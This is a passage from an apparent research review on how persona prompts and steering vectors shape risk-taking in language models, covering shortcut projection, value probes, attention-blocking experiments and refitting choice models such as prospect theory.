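In the Columbia Card Task, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards are losing cards, what each good card pays and what a losing card costs. It then states how many cards it would turn over. In the balloon task, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the model loses the money. The behavioral measure is the log-odds of choosing more than half the maximum number of cards or pumps. One questionnaire covers the Big Five personality traits without mentioning risk, and the other asks about 30 risky activities, such as skydiving or betting a day's income on a race.

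The researchers compared the results of adding each direction to the middle layers with the results of subtracting it. They did the same with eight random directions in each model. An effect passed if it went the intended way and differed from the average random effect by more than 3.5 standard deviations. They chose this standard because a test against zero would have counted shifts of a fraction of a card as effects.

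| Source of the direction | Methods | Behavioral tests passed | Median effect on behavior | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 2 | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 2 | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

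The effects are in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. For the own-choice methods, the researchers ranked card layouts (or balloon settings) by how far the model expected to go, then contrasted the activations for high-ranked ones with those for low-ranked ones. These directions therefore do not depend on a persona's text.

A study that measured only what the model said about itself would have concluded that the directions from trait descriptions control risk-taking.

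### Removing shortcuts by projection

Only the directions from task instructions changed both choices and questionnaire answers, so they look like the best evidence for a general risk direction. But one of the instructions tells the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction might just make the model give larger numbers, which are the risky answers in both tasks.

Comparing the direction with random ones can't rule this out, because a direction that only pushed the model towards large numbers would also easily exceed a random effect. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve "shortcut" directions from contrasts that don't describe a risk attitude. Some contrast instructions to turn over many or few cards, make many or few pumps, or choose a large or small number. Others contrast numerals, task vocabulary with the number held fixed, rating formats, or agreement and disagreement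 with questionnaire-style statements.

They then removed these directions from each steering vector v. If q₁ to q₁₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the shortcuts, the cleaned vector is:

v′ = v − Σⱼ (v·qⱼ)·qⱼ

Each v·qⱼ is the amount of v that lies along qⱼ, so v′ has no component along any shortcut. With a single shortcut (1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The researchers removed these components separately at every layer they steered.

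The cleaned task-instruction directions kept 32% of their behavioral effect (95% interval 18–47%), while the own-choice directions kept 74% (69–80%). The loss for task instructions came mostly from removing number-related cues. Removing only the two directions for many cards and many pumps left 43% of the effect, but removing the rating format or the task vocabulary left all of it.

The 32% figure depends on how the researchers combined results from different models and methods. Dividing the average cleaned effect by the average original effect gives 14%, but little of the effect remained on either calculation. At steering strengths from 0.5 to 8, the cleaned task-instruction directions never passed the random-direction test on average, but they kept about 60% of their effect on questionnaires.

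Removing 5% of a task-instruction vector's length eliminated 59% of its effect, so a low cosine similarity with a shortcut is not enough to rule out the shortcut.

In this task, taking a risk means turning over many cards, so the projection may have removed part of what the researchers wanted to find. They acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended policy. However, the own-choice directions also made the model turn over more cards, and they were fairly robust to the same removal. The direction for "turn over many cards" also had a larger effect on the card task than the explicit risk instruction did (2.9 against 1.9 in log-odds). The results can therefore be explained without assuming that the instruction changed a risk attitude. A task in which the risky answer is sometimes the smaller number would test this more directly.

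Projection leaves in any shortcut that the researchers didn't think of, which makes the retained effect too large. It can also remove part of a real risk direction that overlaps with a shortcut, which makes the retained effect too small. Deletion worked well in the planted-topic experiment of Xenos and colleagues partly because the researchers knew exactly which topic to delete, but researchers in a persona study don't know every shortcut they need to remove.

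The own-choice directions had a different weakness, keeping only 7% of their effect when the researchers used them on the other task. One built from the card task changed the log-odds by 0.85 in that task but by 0.12 in the balloon task. One built from the balloon task changed them by 1.63 in that task but by 0.03 in the card task. If these directions represented a general attitude to risk, they should have affected both tasks.

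The balloon results are less reliable because only about 4% of the models' probability went to valid answers in that task. Still, the failure occurred in both directions. The failure might mean these models have no general risk parameter for a direction to represent. People's behavior on different risk tasks also correlates only weakly.

### Whether the trait prompts changed behavior

A trait direction could fail on behavior because the trait description doesn't affect behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues checked this by putting the same texts in the system prompt and repeating the measurements.

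The trait prompts always changed behavior in the intended direction, but not by much. They typically changed the behavioral log-odds by about one-sixth as much as they changed the questionnaire log-odds. Task instructions changed both by about the same amount. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of log-odds come from different kinds of answers.

Prompting therefore did produce a shift, but the trait directions captured little of it. At the standard strength, steering with the thrill-seeking direction had 1% of the behavioral effect of the thrill-seeking prompt, and at eight times that strength it had 7%. On the questionnaires, the same increase in strength raised the figure from 6% to 21%. The 40 failed behavioral tests are therefore evidence about these directions, not about whether a trait prompt can change risk-taking.

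The directions may have missed the shift because the researchers measured the effect of the trait descriptions on neutral text or on the model's replies to everyday questions, never at the moment of choice. If a persona acts mainly when the model rereads it to compare the options, as suggested in the first section, a contrast built from those measurements would contain little besides the persona's wording.

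Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the reading position can't explain the whole pattern. They read the task-instruction directions at the decision point, and these directions still lost most of their behavioral effect after cleaning. The methods also ranked in much the same order under prompting, which involves no reading position, as under steering. Both points are fair, but neither replaces a direct test with trait personas at the decision point, using the same shortcut removal.

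### When the direction encodes an answer

A contrast can also pick up the wording of the model's response. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a clear case in logical reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to say whether a premise entailed or contradicted a statement. It answered "entailment" every time, so it got every entailment problem right and every contradiction problem wrong. A vector contrasting its successes with its failures therefore also contrasted the two labels.

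Steering along this vector appears to bias the model toward the contradiction label rather than repair its reasoning. Steering raised accuracy on the contradiction problems from 0% to 100%, but when Yuan and Vlachos applied it to problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because 298 of 500 correct answers became false contradictions. On three other benchmarks, adding a constant to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as steering. On the contradiction problems, injecting the vector only at the final label reproduced its full effect, while injecting it only during the preceding reasoning had no effect.

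Random vectors of the same length left the answers unchanged, whereas a vector built after shuffling the success and failure labels flipped the answers. Shuffling should leave only a small difference between the groups, but rescaling the vector to a fixed length magnifies it. That difference probably lies along the axis on which the activations vary most, which here separates the labels. Random directions therefore test whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, not whether the vector pushes the model towards an answer.

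Risk contrasts have the same problem. A bold persona makes the model more likely to answer "gamble", and the activation just before the answer may already reflect this. The contrast could then capture little more than a tendency to say "gamble", which swapping the letters A and B would not remove.

Yuan and Vlachos's test on problems that the model already solves can be adapted to gambles by offering the model a choice between a 50% chance of $10 and a sure $20. The gamble is worse at every positive ρ, so a direction that only raises ρ should leave the model declining it. A direction that pushes the model towards gambling will make it accept the gamble more often. Yuan and Vlachos also suggest balancing the answer labels within the contrast, swapping the labels, and projecting out the directions that the output layer uses for those labels.

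The own-choice directions of Kocielnik and colleagues seem to contain little push towards large numbers. Such a push was possible because the researchers read the directions just before the model states a number. But large numbers are risky in both of their tasks, so the push should have carried over from one task to the other, and very little did.

### Poor layers and weak doses

When steering along a direction has no effect, the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or too small a dose. This explanation is often reasonable, since the betting direction of Lee and colleagues worked at six layers but not at one. Several controls can test it.

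| Possible reason for no effect | Control | Kocielnik and colleagues | *Representation Without Control* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose was too small | Try several doses, with random directions at each | Doses from 0.5 to 8, with matched random directions | Four doses and one reversed dose, compared with no steering |
| The layer was wrong | Try several layers | Three nested bands of middle layers | Layer 18 only |
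| The direction does nothing anywhere | Measure another outcome that it should affect | Trait directions changed questionnaire answers | The share of prompts that the model labeled "realized" rose from 14% to 20% |
| Steering cannot affect this task | Use a different direction at the same layers and dose | Own-choice directions passed every behavioral test | No other direction tested |

The layer and dose are unlikely to explain the null result of Kocielnik and colleagues. At the same layers and doses, the trait directions changed questionnaire answers but not behavior, while other directions did change behavior. The trait directions' average behavioral effect stayed between 0 and 1.3 standard deviations of the random effects at every dose. At higher doses, a few combinations of model and task moved towards risk, nearly all in the balloon task. Qwen moved away from risk in the card task,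 which suggests side effects rather than a weak general attitude.

The null result in *Representation Without Control* is much easier to attribute to the intervention. The researchers argue that even if the dose was too small, reversing it should still have moved bets in the opposite direction. But they couldn't have seen the direction of an effect that was too small to detect, especially when steering also disrupted the answer format. At each dose, they could compare only about 480 of the 648 prompts with the unsteered results.

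Their check that the direction could affect the model's judgment was also weak. The model still labeled few of the prompts "realized", and its accuracy stayed near chance. This check used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts contained the instructions twice.

The doses may have been large enough. The largest was 150, and the average gap in scores between the paper and realized versions of the betting and investment prompts was 137. These numbers are comparable only if the researchers measured scores and doses on the same scale. But they added the dose at one layer and only at the last token, whereas the framing can affect many layers and every later position in the prompt. They propose trying layers 14 to 22, all token positions and several layers at once. They would also need to choose the best layer on separate data, as Gilg and colleagues did.

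## Separating a changed parameter from changed option values

A direction passes the tests for wording if it predicts choices under held-out personas and keeps its effect after researchers project out the shortcuts that Kocielnik and colleagues identified. It could still represent how much the options seem to be worth instead of a parameter such as ρ. The same ambiguity is easier to see in behavior.

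### Two explanations for one refusal

Without a persona, a model takes a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $40. In another context, it takes the $40. One explanation is that ρ has fallen from 1 to 0.7. The gamble then has a utility of 0.5 × 100^0.7 = 12.56, and the sure amount has a utility of 40^0.7 = 13.23. Another explanation is that ρ is still 1, but the context has made the model doubt the stated odds, so that it multiplies every chance of winning by 0.76. The gamble is then worth $38, less than the sure $40.

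Changing the odds helps to separate a lower ρ from doubt about the odds, but changing the stakes, which helped to separate curvature from bias, does not. A lower ρ makes this gamble worth 37% of its prize and doubt makes it worth 38%, whether the prize is $100 or $1 million. But if the choice is between a 95% chance of $100 and a sure $90, a model with ρ = 0.7 accepts the gamble, which has an expected utility of 23.86 against 23.33 for the sure amount. A model that discounts the odds refuses it because it values the gamble at $72.20.

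People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* accounts for this with the weight w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). The table gives the sure amount that each kind of chooser would value as much as the gamble.

| Gamble | Lower curvature (ρ = 0.7) | Discounted odds (× 0.76) | Human-style weighting (γ = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
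| 50% chance of $100 | $37.15 | $38.00 | $38.11 |
| 95% chance of $100 | $92.93 | $72.20 | $72.61 |
| 10% chance of $100 | $3.73 | $7.60 | $19.57 |

All three choosers refuse the original gamble. Offering the near-certainty identifies the one with lower ρ, and distinguishing the other two requires the long shot.

If k is the discount on the odds, the indifference point S* for a prize G satisfies:

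ln(S*/G) = (1/ρ) · (ln p + ln k)

On a plot of ln(S*/G) against ln p, a change in ρ changes the line's slope, and a change in k moves the line up or down. In the example, the tilted line and the lowered line cross at a probability of about 53%, where both changes produce the same S*. A coin flip is therefore almost the worst gamble for telling the two changes apart, even though it is the most natural one to offer.

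Some distortions are impossible to detect with gambles of this kind. Tak and colleagues use the weighting function w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α], in which α sets the shape of the curve and β its overall pessimism. The indifference point then satisfies:

ln(S*/G) = −(β/ρ) · (−ln p)^α

The indifference points depend on β and ρ only through the ratio β/ρ, so halving ρ has the same effect on every indifference point as doubling β. With α = 1, a chooser with ρ = 1 and β = 1.43 matches the whole ρ = 0.7 column of the table. The fall in ρ and the very low probability weights that Tak and colleagues found under fear prompts may therefore be two descriptions of the same refusals. In their first analysis of risky choice, they fixed ρ at 1 and used the stated probabilities without weighting them, which left only τ and b to account for the effect of fear.

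The log-odds contain a little more information, because multiplying all the amounts by m multiplies ΔU by m^ρ, but using this to estimate ρ requires τ to be the same at all stakes. Gambles with two prizes are a safer way to distinguish a change in ρ from a change in β. Suppose a gamble pays $100 half the time and $60 otherwise. The chooser with ρ = 0.7 values it at about $79. The chooser with β = 1.43 gives the larger prize a weight of only 0.37 and values the gamble at about $75. If the alternative is a sure $77, the first chooser prefers the gamble and the second prefers the sure amount.

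Language models could plausibly distort the odds. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated probability distortion and risk aversion together in a task where players guess whether a coin is in a red or a blue box, and found that all five models distorted the probabilities more than people did. The problem also affects research on people. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) attributes the many "risk-averse" choices in Holt and Laury's standard test to assuming the wrong utility curve.

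Both explanations are of little use if the formula fits the choices badly. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), prospect theory described the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct poorly even when the odds were exact. Wang and colleagues predicted most of the same Llama model's choices with a different utility function, so a poor fit doesn't mean the choices were erratic.

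### Crossing contexts with options

In the general design, the researcher presents the same grid of gambles in every context and compares the pattern of choices over the whole grid between contexts. The grid includes probabilities from about 10% to 95%, several prizes, some two-prize gambles, and sure amounts on both sides of each indifference point.

The grid should also present the same gambles in different settings. A persona might distrust casinos but not drug trials, and so lower the value of a gamble only when it is set in a casino. No single value of ρ can describe that change. In the bandit experiments, the arms' names had this kind of effect on their values.

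It also helps to include a context that should change only the odds the model assumes, such as a note that one winning ticket in four is never paid out. A model that applies the note should multiply each chance of winning by 0.75. If the fit returns a lower ρ instead, the design can't separate the two explanations. Using a bold and a cautious persona, each with and without the note, gives four contexts in which assumed odds and risk attitude vary independently. Abels and colleagues similarly built their 24 personas by combining different weights on payoffs, equality and the environment.

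A changed parameter is harder to separate from changed option values when the model has to learn the odds. In the foraging game of Okada and colleagues, a bold persona could raise θ, the game's version of ρ, or lower the model's estimate of the danger. Either change would make the agent move further forward. For the second explanation to hold, the bold agents would have had to underestimate the danger even though predators caught them in 58% of the last 60 solo rounds, compared with 27% for the neutral agents, and the prompt listed those attacks. A version of the game that stated the attack probabilities would test that explanation, because the gap between personas should disappear if it came from what the agents had learned about the danger.

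Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with stated gambles in *More Than Just Style*. They trained two variants of each of four open-weight models, one to favor logic ("Thinking") and one to favor personal values ("Feeling"). They then added the calculated expected payoffs to the choice problems, leaving the odds and prizes unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 82.5% of the Thinking variant's choices and 50.0% of the Feeling variant's. The Thinking variant changed more in all four models.

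If a model had already worked out the expected payoffs, the added figures should have given it no new information, whatever its ρ. The results therefore suggest that the variants differ partly in how they estimate or use the payoffs. However, printing the payoffs may also encourage the model to pick the bigger number, and a count of altered choices doesn't show the direction of the changes. The variants also differ in their weights, which a prompt can't change.

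### Two readings for every option

The same crossed design works inside the network. At each gamble's tokens, in each context, the researcher takes two readings. One is the activation's score on the candidate direction, which comes from a contrast between contexts. The other comes from a separate value probe, trained in the baseline context to predict the gambles' indifference points. Either reading can be split into parts:

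s(c, i) = s̄ + C(c) + O(i) + I(c, i)

Here s̄ is the overall average, C(c) depends only on the context, O(i) depends only on the option, and I(c, i) depends on the combination of context and option. A parameter-like reading should consist almost entirely of C(c). A value reading should have a large O(i), because some gambles are worth more than others in every context.

A reading that consists only of C(c) still has to pass the tests for wording.

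For the value probe, the interaction I(c, i) is the useful part. The two explanations of the original refusal predict different changes from the baseline:

| Gamble | Change in worth if ρ falls to 0.7 | Change in worth if the odds shrink by 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | −$12.85 | −$12.00 |
| 95% chance of $100 | −$2.07 | −$22.80 |
| 10% chance of $100 | −$6.27 | −$2.40 |

If the value readings follow the middle column, the persona has changed the options' values as a lower ρ would. This could happen even if no direction in the network represents ρ.

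The probe's scale may differ between contexts, which would distort the comparison, so the pattern across gambles is more trustworthy than the size of any one change. The probe may also have learned to track the printed odds, in which case its readings won't change with the persona at all.

The third problem is that the candidate direction may contain the average drop in value. Removing the value probe's direction from it may leave some value information behind, even though the two no longer overlap. When Gilg and colleagues deleted their value direction from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted preferences for similar tasks almost as well. Only predictions for new topics collapsed.

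### A value reading that follows the persona

Gilg and colleagues provide the best evidence that a probe can track value rather than description. Their method follows *Utility Engineering* (2025), which fitted utilities to models' choices between outcomes and trained linear probes to predict those utilities. Gilg and colleagues used 6,000 tasks in place of outcomes and tested Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

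Their central test changes the persona but not the tasks. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless rewrite on the same topic, filled in a compliant response, and read the probe at the end of that response. With no persona, Gemma's probe scored the harmful version 4.52 lower than the harmless one on average. With an evil persona, it scored the harmful version 1.15 higher.

The evil persona's text is part of the conversation, so a description of the conversation might be enough to produce this reversal. To check, the researchers ran the same test on the baseline described earlier, a probe trained on a text encoder. Its gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. In Gemma, a persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences, also narrowed the gap without reversing it, so adding a persona is not enough to cause the reversal.

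The encoder is an imperfect baseline because it also captures some of what a persona changes. Its ranking of true and false statements reversed when the prompt told the model to lie. The reversal for harmful tasks was also narrower than the headline suggests, appearing only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap narrowed without crossing zero.

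In another test, closer to the crossed design, the researchers wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in one sentence, which gave the character either a liking or a dislike for some topic. When the two versions were compared, the matching task ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases with Gemma's probe and in 26 of 28 with Qwen's. A parameter that is constant over options could not produce this change in the value of a particular option.

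The probe also transfers between personas. The researchers trained a probe under each of seven personas: the default assistant and six others, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. They then used each probe to predict every other persona's preferences from Gemma's activations under that other persona. In all 42 combinations, this worked better than assuming that the two personas had the same preferences. For example, the assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's utilities, but the assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24.

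That is still a weak prediction. Among the non-assistant personas, the probes' predictions correlated more strongly with the utilities of the persona they were trained on (0.67 on average) than with those of the persona they were meant to predict (0.43). In a conference abstract, Gilg and colleagues call the representation "largely shared across personas", but in the full paper they claim only that some preference information transfers, which seems the better description.

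Probes trained on different personas transferred across personas, even though their weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.09. A low similarity between a candidate direction and a value probe is therefore poor evidence that they measure different things.

The steering described in the first section moved Gemma's chance of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to 0.99 over the range of steering strengths. Under the six non-default personas, the average range was about 0.05 to 0.95. Steering could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which is hard to explain if the direction only represents obedience to the persona.

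An earlier report from the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a shift of only about 17% on borderline pairs, so the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In Qwen, steering barely changed the choices at any of the six layers tested. Although the direction can control choices in Gemma, deleting it left 98% to 99% of them unchanged, so Gemma can also choose without it.

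These results support the idea that different personas can act through a shared representation of value. In a study of risk, contrasting a bold persona with a cautious one could pick up changes in that representation even if neither persona set a parameter like ρ.

None of the tasks involved gambles, though. A persona that makes harmful requests attractive changes which things have value, whereas a lower ρ changes how value grows with the amount of money. *Utility Engineering* did study lotteries, and found that the utilities fitted to them were closer to the expected utility of their outcomes in larger models. But that result is based on the models' choices, and the paper's probes were applied to individual outcomes rather than lotteries. The missing experiment would apply a value probe to a grid of gambles under bold and cautious personas, with a text encoder as the baseline.

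### A risk persona that changes color choices

A change in ρ should affect only choices where the amounts or the odds matter. Neither matters in the phone-case question that Ren and colleagues used, because the two cases have the same price, fit and grip. The risk description still shifted the answers.

The main test used 477 held-out decision problems that varied the persona's patience or appetite for risk and asked about color or sound. A choice counted as shifted if switching the persona changed its probability by more than 15 percentage points. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, such as muted colors, at most 3.6% of the problems shifted. When it stated that the user had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% shifted, depending on the model. The test required the split between the options to stay the same when the persona changed, but the split did not have to be even.

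The models had usually registered the statement. In 515 of 800 comparisons on a separate set of questions, a model shifted its choices even though it correctly reported at least 90% of the time that the user had no preference.

Part of the effect seems to come from an association between risk-taking and vividness. When the choice was between red and blue of equal saturation, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2-32B shifted on almost none of the 40 questions. But Gemma-2-27B shifted on 39, so vividness doesn't explain the whole effect.

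The association can also distort a measurement of risk attitude. In 60 choices between funds, the researchers measured how much more often a model picked the volatile fund for a user with a high appetite for risk than for one with a low appetite. The average difference was 95.0 percentage points when the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and 69.5 when it had a muted one. The returns were the same, and the prompt described the colors as random. A choice model that left out color would attribute a larger change in risk attitude to the persona when the volatile fund's brochure was vivid. Three of the five models showed this gap, and the other two showed little or none.

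These models were predicting a described user's choices, so the results may not apply to a model that chooses for itself. They still suggest a useful control. If a direction represents ρ, adding it should change choices between gambles but not choices between phone cases.

### How the persona reaches the choice

The attention-blocking experiments of Ren and colleagues, outlined earlier, traced how the risk description affects the answer. In an attention layer, each position in the text compares its own query vector with a key vector at every earlier position. The comparisons set the weights with which it averages those positions' value vectors. ("Value" is only a technical name here and has nothing to do with what an option is worth.)

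The description could affect a color choice by changing how the network encodes the "no preference" clause, or the options and the question could draw on the description directly. The researchers tested both routes in five models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, using 80 questions that the persona should not affect:

1. They switched the risk or patience description with nothing blocked. The choice probabilities changed by 0.328 on average.
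2. They blocked attention from the "no preference" clause to the description. The change fell in Gemma-2-27B but grew in the other four models, to an average of 0.404.
3. They blocked attention from the options and the question to the description instead. The average change fell to 0.065, and the models still reported the user's neutrality correctly at least 97.7% of the time.
4. They blocked randomly chosen attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) or text spans of the same length. This had only weak or inconsistent effects.
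5. They applied the blocking from step 3 to 40 questions that the persona should affect. Only 2.9% of the intended effect remained.

Blocking just the 20% of heads with the most influence reduced the unwanted change to 0.096 but left only 52% of the intended effect. The persona seems to influence relevant and irrelevant choices by the same route.

A definite color preference stops the unwanted shifts in another way. To test attention weights and value vectors separately, the researchers took one from a prompt with a definite preference and the other from a neutral prompt. Using only the definite prompt's attention weights had small and inconsistent effects. Using only its value vectors cut the unwanted shifts by 87.3% to 99.3% and kept at least 92% of the persona's intended effect on other questions. The stated preference therefore works mostly by giving one option a strong advantage, while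 the model can still draw on the risk description.

A strong advantage can hide a persona's influence without removing it. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are M + h under one persona and M − h under the other, where M is the tendency they share and h is the persona's push. The change in choice probability is:

|σ(M + h) − σ(M − h)|

With h = 3, this is 90 percentage points when M = 0 but less than one point when M = 8. On the color questions, the stated preferences moved the log-odds by between 6.2 and 37.1. They also reduced the difference between the personas from 2.95–9.85 to 0.09–0.72, so the push itself became smaller.

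The same arithmetic applies to gambles. A persona that adds a constant to the log-odds will change choice rates a lot when the options are close and hardly at all when one is obviously better. The persona's effect then looks as if it depends on the options' values, so researchers using the crossed design should compare log-odds instead of choice rates.

### A stored parameter or a fresh reading

The blocking results seem to favor a fresh reading of the prompt at each choice over a stored parameter, but they don't clearly separate the two. In either case, an option's tokens can receive information about the persona only through attention. The experiment shows that most of this information comes directly from the persona's own tokens, not through the clause that follows them.

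When the persona comes first, the network computes the keys and values at the persona tokens once, before any option appears, and later tokens can't change them. They could store a number like ρ that the network uses for every gamble, or a general description of a bold character from which it works out something different for each pair of options. Blocking attention to these tokens removes the influence in both cases.

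The color shifts make the general description more plausible, since a number like ρ has no use in choosing a phone case. But a network could hold both and use the number only for gambles. Ren and colleagues also found that, before the options appeared, the difference between the personas was barely aligned with the direction that separates the two answers (cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.10). After the options appeared, the similarity rose to between 0.64 and 0.95 on the color questions. A stored ρ would produce the same pattern, because it doesn't favor any answer until there are gambles to compare.

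Swapping internal states between prompts gives more direct evidence. In one Mistral model, Ren and colleagues found a position at layer 31 of 40 where a probe could identify the stated color preference with 99.6% accuracy, but swapping the state there between prompts did not change the answers. Lee and colleagues found that swapping the layer-22 state between their gambling prompts also left the bets unchanged. But when Ren and colleagues swapped the keys and values for the whole preference statement at every layer, the full effect on choices transferred. The influential information seems to be spread over several positions or layers, so a failed swap at one site provides little evidence about whether a parameter exists.

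Swapping the whole statement also transfers its wording, so a more informative experiment would change only the part of the persona's cached vectors along the candidate direction. If this part acts like ρ, changing it should affect all gambles in the pattern the formula predicts, and the result should be the same for differently worded personas.

*When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026) describes a simpler intervention: setting the cached keys or values at earlier goal tokens to zero in selected layers, then repeating the decision. Zeroing a key sets its attention score to zero, but its position can still receive substantial attention weight. Zeroing the values removes the content more reliably.

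Late activations may represent the choice itself. Gilg and colleagues copied Gemma's activations at the end of the user's turn into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. At layers 28 to 34, this reversed more than half of the choices. A researcher contrasting activations at that position could therefore mistake the decision to gamble for an attitude to risk.

In repeated tasks, the text of earlier rounds can also carry a persona's influence. A bold persona's first choices in the foraging game stay in the prompt, and the model may simply continue the pattern. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Replacing one persona's cache with another's also imports the text that the other persona wrote, so the study adds a control in which both caches are computed from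 the same text and differ only in the system prompt. A researcher could apply the same control to the foraging game by switching the persona after 60 rounds and keeping the history. An immediate move to a different location would show that the model still uses the persona's text, while no move would suggest that it now follows the history instead.

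## Steering along the direction and refitting the choice model

If a direction acts like ρ, adding it to the residual stream should change the model's choices as the choice formula predicts for a new value of ρ. Many steering studies test only whether the model takes more risks. This is a weaker test, because a model can take more risks for several reasons, most of which don't involve ρ.

### Why more gambling is not enough

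Suppose the model answers with the word "gamble" or "safe". Leaving out a final rescaling step, the log-odds of "gamble" are a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's residual stream, h:

L = r·h

The weights r are the difference between the output layer's weights for the two words. Adding a dose d of a direction v gives:

r·(h + d·v) = r·h + d·(r·v)

The extra term does not depend on the gamble, so it raises the log-odds by the same amount for every gamble. This is a change in the bias b in the choice formula.

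A steering vector can change ρ or τ only if it interacts with the options' values in later layers. For example, it might change how strongly a later attention layer attends to the tokens that state the prize. Adding a vector near the end of the network, as with the behavior-aligned vectors in Gemma-2-9B, leaves few layers for this interaction.

The next table starts from a model with ρ = 1 whose log-odds of gambling on three coin flips are −2, 0 and 2. Each utility is divided by the largest prize's utility, so τ is 20.

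| Gamble | Sure amount | Unsteered | b raised by 1 | τ halved | ρ raised to 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $60 | 12% | 27% | 27% | 25% |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | 50% | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 50% chance of $100 | $40 | 88% | 95% | 73% | 95% |
| 95% chance of $100 | $95 | 50% | 73% | 50% | 54% |

In a study that offered only the unattractive gamble in the top row, all three changes would roughly double the rate of gambling. Adding the other two coin flips distinguishes the change in τ, which makes the model gamble less often when the gamble is attractive. But the new bias and the new ρ still produce almost the same gambling rates on all three coin flips, and only the near-certain gamble separates them.

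With open-weight models, researchers can subtract the unsteered log-odds from the steered log-odds for each gamble and compare the differences with what each parameter predicts. A small change in b adds a constant. A small change in τ adds an amount proportional to ΔU. A small change in ρ adds an amount proportional to:

p·g^ρ·ln g − s^ρ·ln s

Here g and s are the prize and the sure amount as fractions of the largest prize. At ρ = 1, the expression is nearly constant across the three coin flips (0.31, 0.35 and 0.37), but it is 0.05 for the near-certain gamble.

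If the model answers "A" or "B", a vector that the output layer reads directly adds a constant to the log-odds of "A". Swapping the order of the options distinguishes this effect from a change in b. The vector can change b only if later layers combine it with information about which letter stands for the gamble.

Exploration requires the same kind of interaction. In the horizon task, a direction that acts like the information bonus φ has to favor whichever arm is less known. A direction that raises the noise T has to weaken preferences in equal-information games as well. Rahn and colleagues' vector made Mixtral's choices more varied, but we can't tell whether it changed φ or T without refitting the choice model.

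### The protocol

Steering and refitting takes seven steps:

1. Choose the layers and the range of doses on one set of gambles, and keep a new set for the test.
2. Run the same gambles at several doses in both directions, including zero.
3. Repeat the runs with random directions of the same length.
4. Remove the direction as well as adding it.
5. Count the unreadable answers at each dose, and check that the reasoning still makes sense.
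6. Refit ρ, τ and b at every dose, including the doses of the random directions.
7. Repeat the test on a second task in which the risky answer takes a different form.

Testing both positive and negative doses matters because a direction that acts like ρ should raise the fitted ρ at positive doses and lower it at negative ones, whereas a direction that merely disrupts the model will tend to lower τ at both.

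Even a random direction can change a fitted parameter. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each part of the network uses it. Adding a steering vector that is as long as the residual stream and perpendicular to it increases the total length by a factor of √2, so rescaling shrinks the original contents to 71% of their former size. Log-odds of −2, 0 and 2 could then become −1.4, 0 and 1.4, and the refit would return a lower τ even though the vector was unrelated to decisions.

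The number of random directions limits how convincing the comparison can be. Lee and colleagues used twenty for their main test on Gemma and five for the equivalent test on Llama. If the candidate direction were no different from a random one, it would still have the largest effect 5% of the time with twenty random directions and 17% of the time with five.

Adding a direction tests whether it can change choices, while removing it tests whether the model's ordinary choices depend on it. Removal is a crude test because it sets the score along the direction to zero. If the score normally lies between 9 and 11, zero is much further from normal than any persona would move it. Setting the score to its average under the baseline prompt is a smaller change. In Gemma, removing half of Lee and colleagues' betting direction lowered the average bet slightly more than removing all of it (to 2.6% of the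 balance instead of 2.8%), so the effect didn't increase steadily with the amount removed.

Counting unreadable answers as refusals to gamble can make a model look more cautious than it is. If a fifth of the answers are unreadable at a high dose, gambling rates of 12%, 50% and 88% become about 10%, 40% and 70%. On the slot machine task, Lee and colleagues analyzed a dose only if at least 80% of Gemma's replies, or 50% of Llama's, contained a readable bet. Excluding the unreadable replies could also bias the results, since they may be more common for some gambles than for others.

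A model can also give a valid answer after incoherent reasoning. Tak and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B, steered towards fear, chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model wrote that it was shaking, repeatedly lost track of the question, and then answered "B", a valid option. A check for a valid letter alone would have accepted this response.

In one of the two main studies of steered risk-taking, Lee and colleagues ran most of these controls but did not fit a choice model. In the other, Tak and colleagues fitted choice models but compared their vectors only with prompts and the unsteered model.

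### Prompts against vectors

Tak and colleagues induced emotions in Qwen3-4B with prompts and with steering vectors. In the prompts, they told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and listed statements that express it. They took the vectors from a probe that separated emotional from neutral texts in GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labeled by emotion. They added these vectors at layers 25 and 26 while the model wrote its reasoning and answer.

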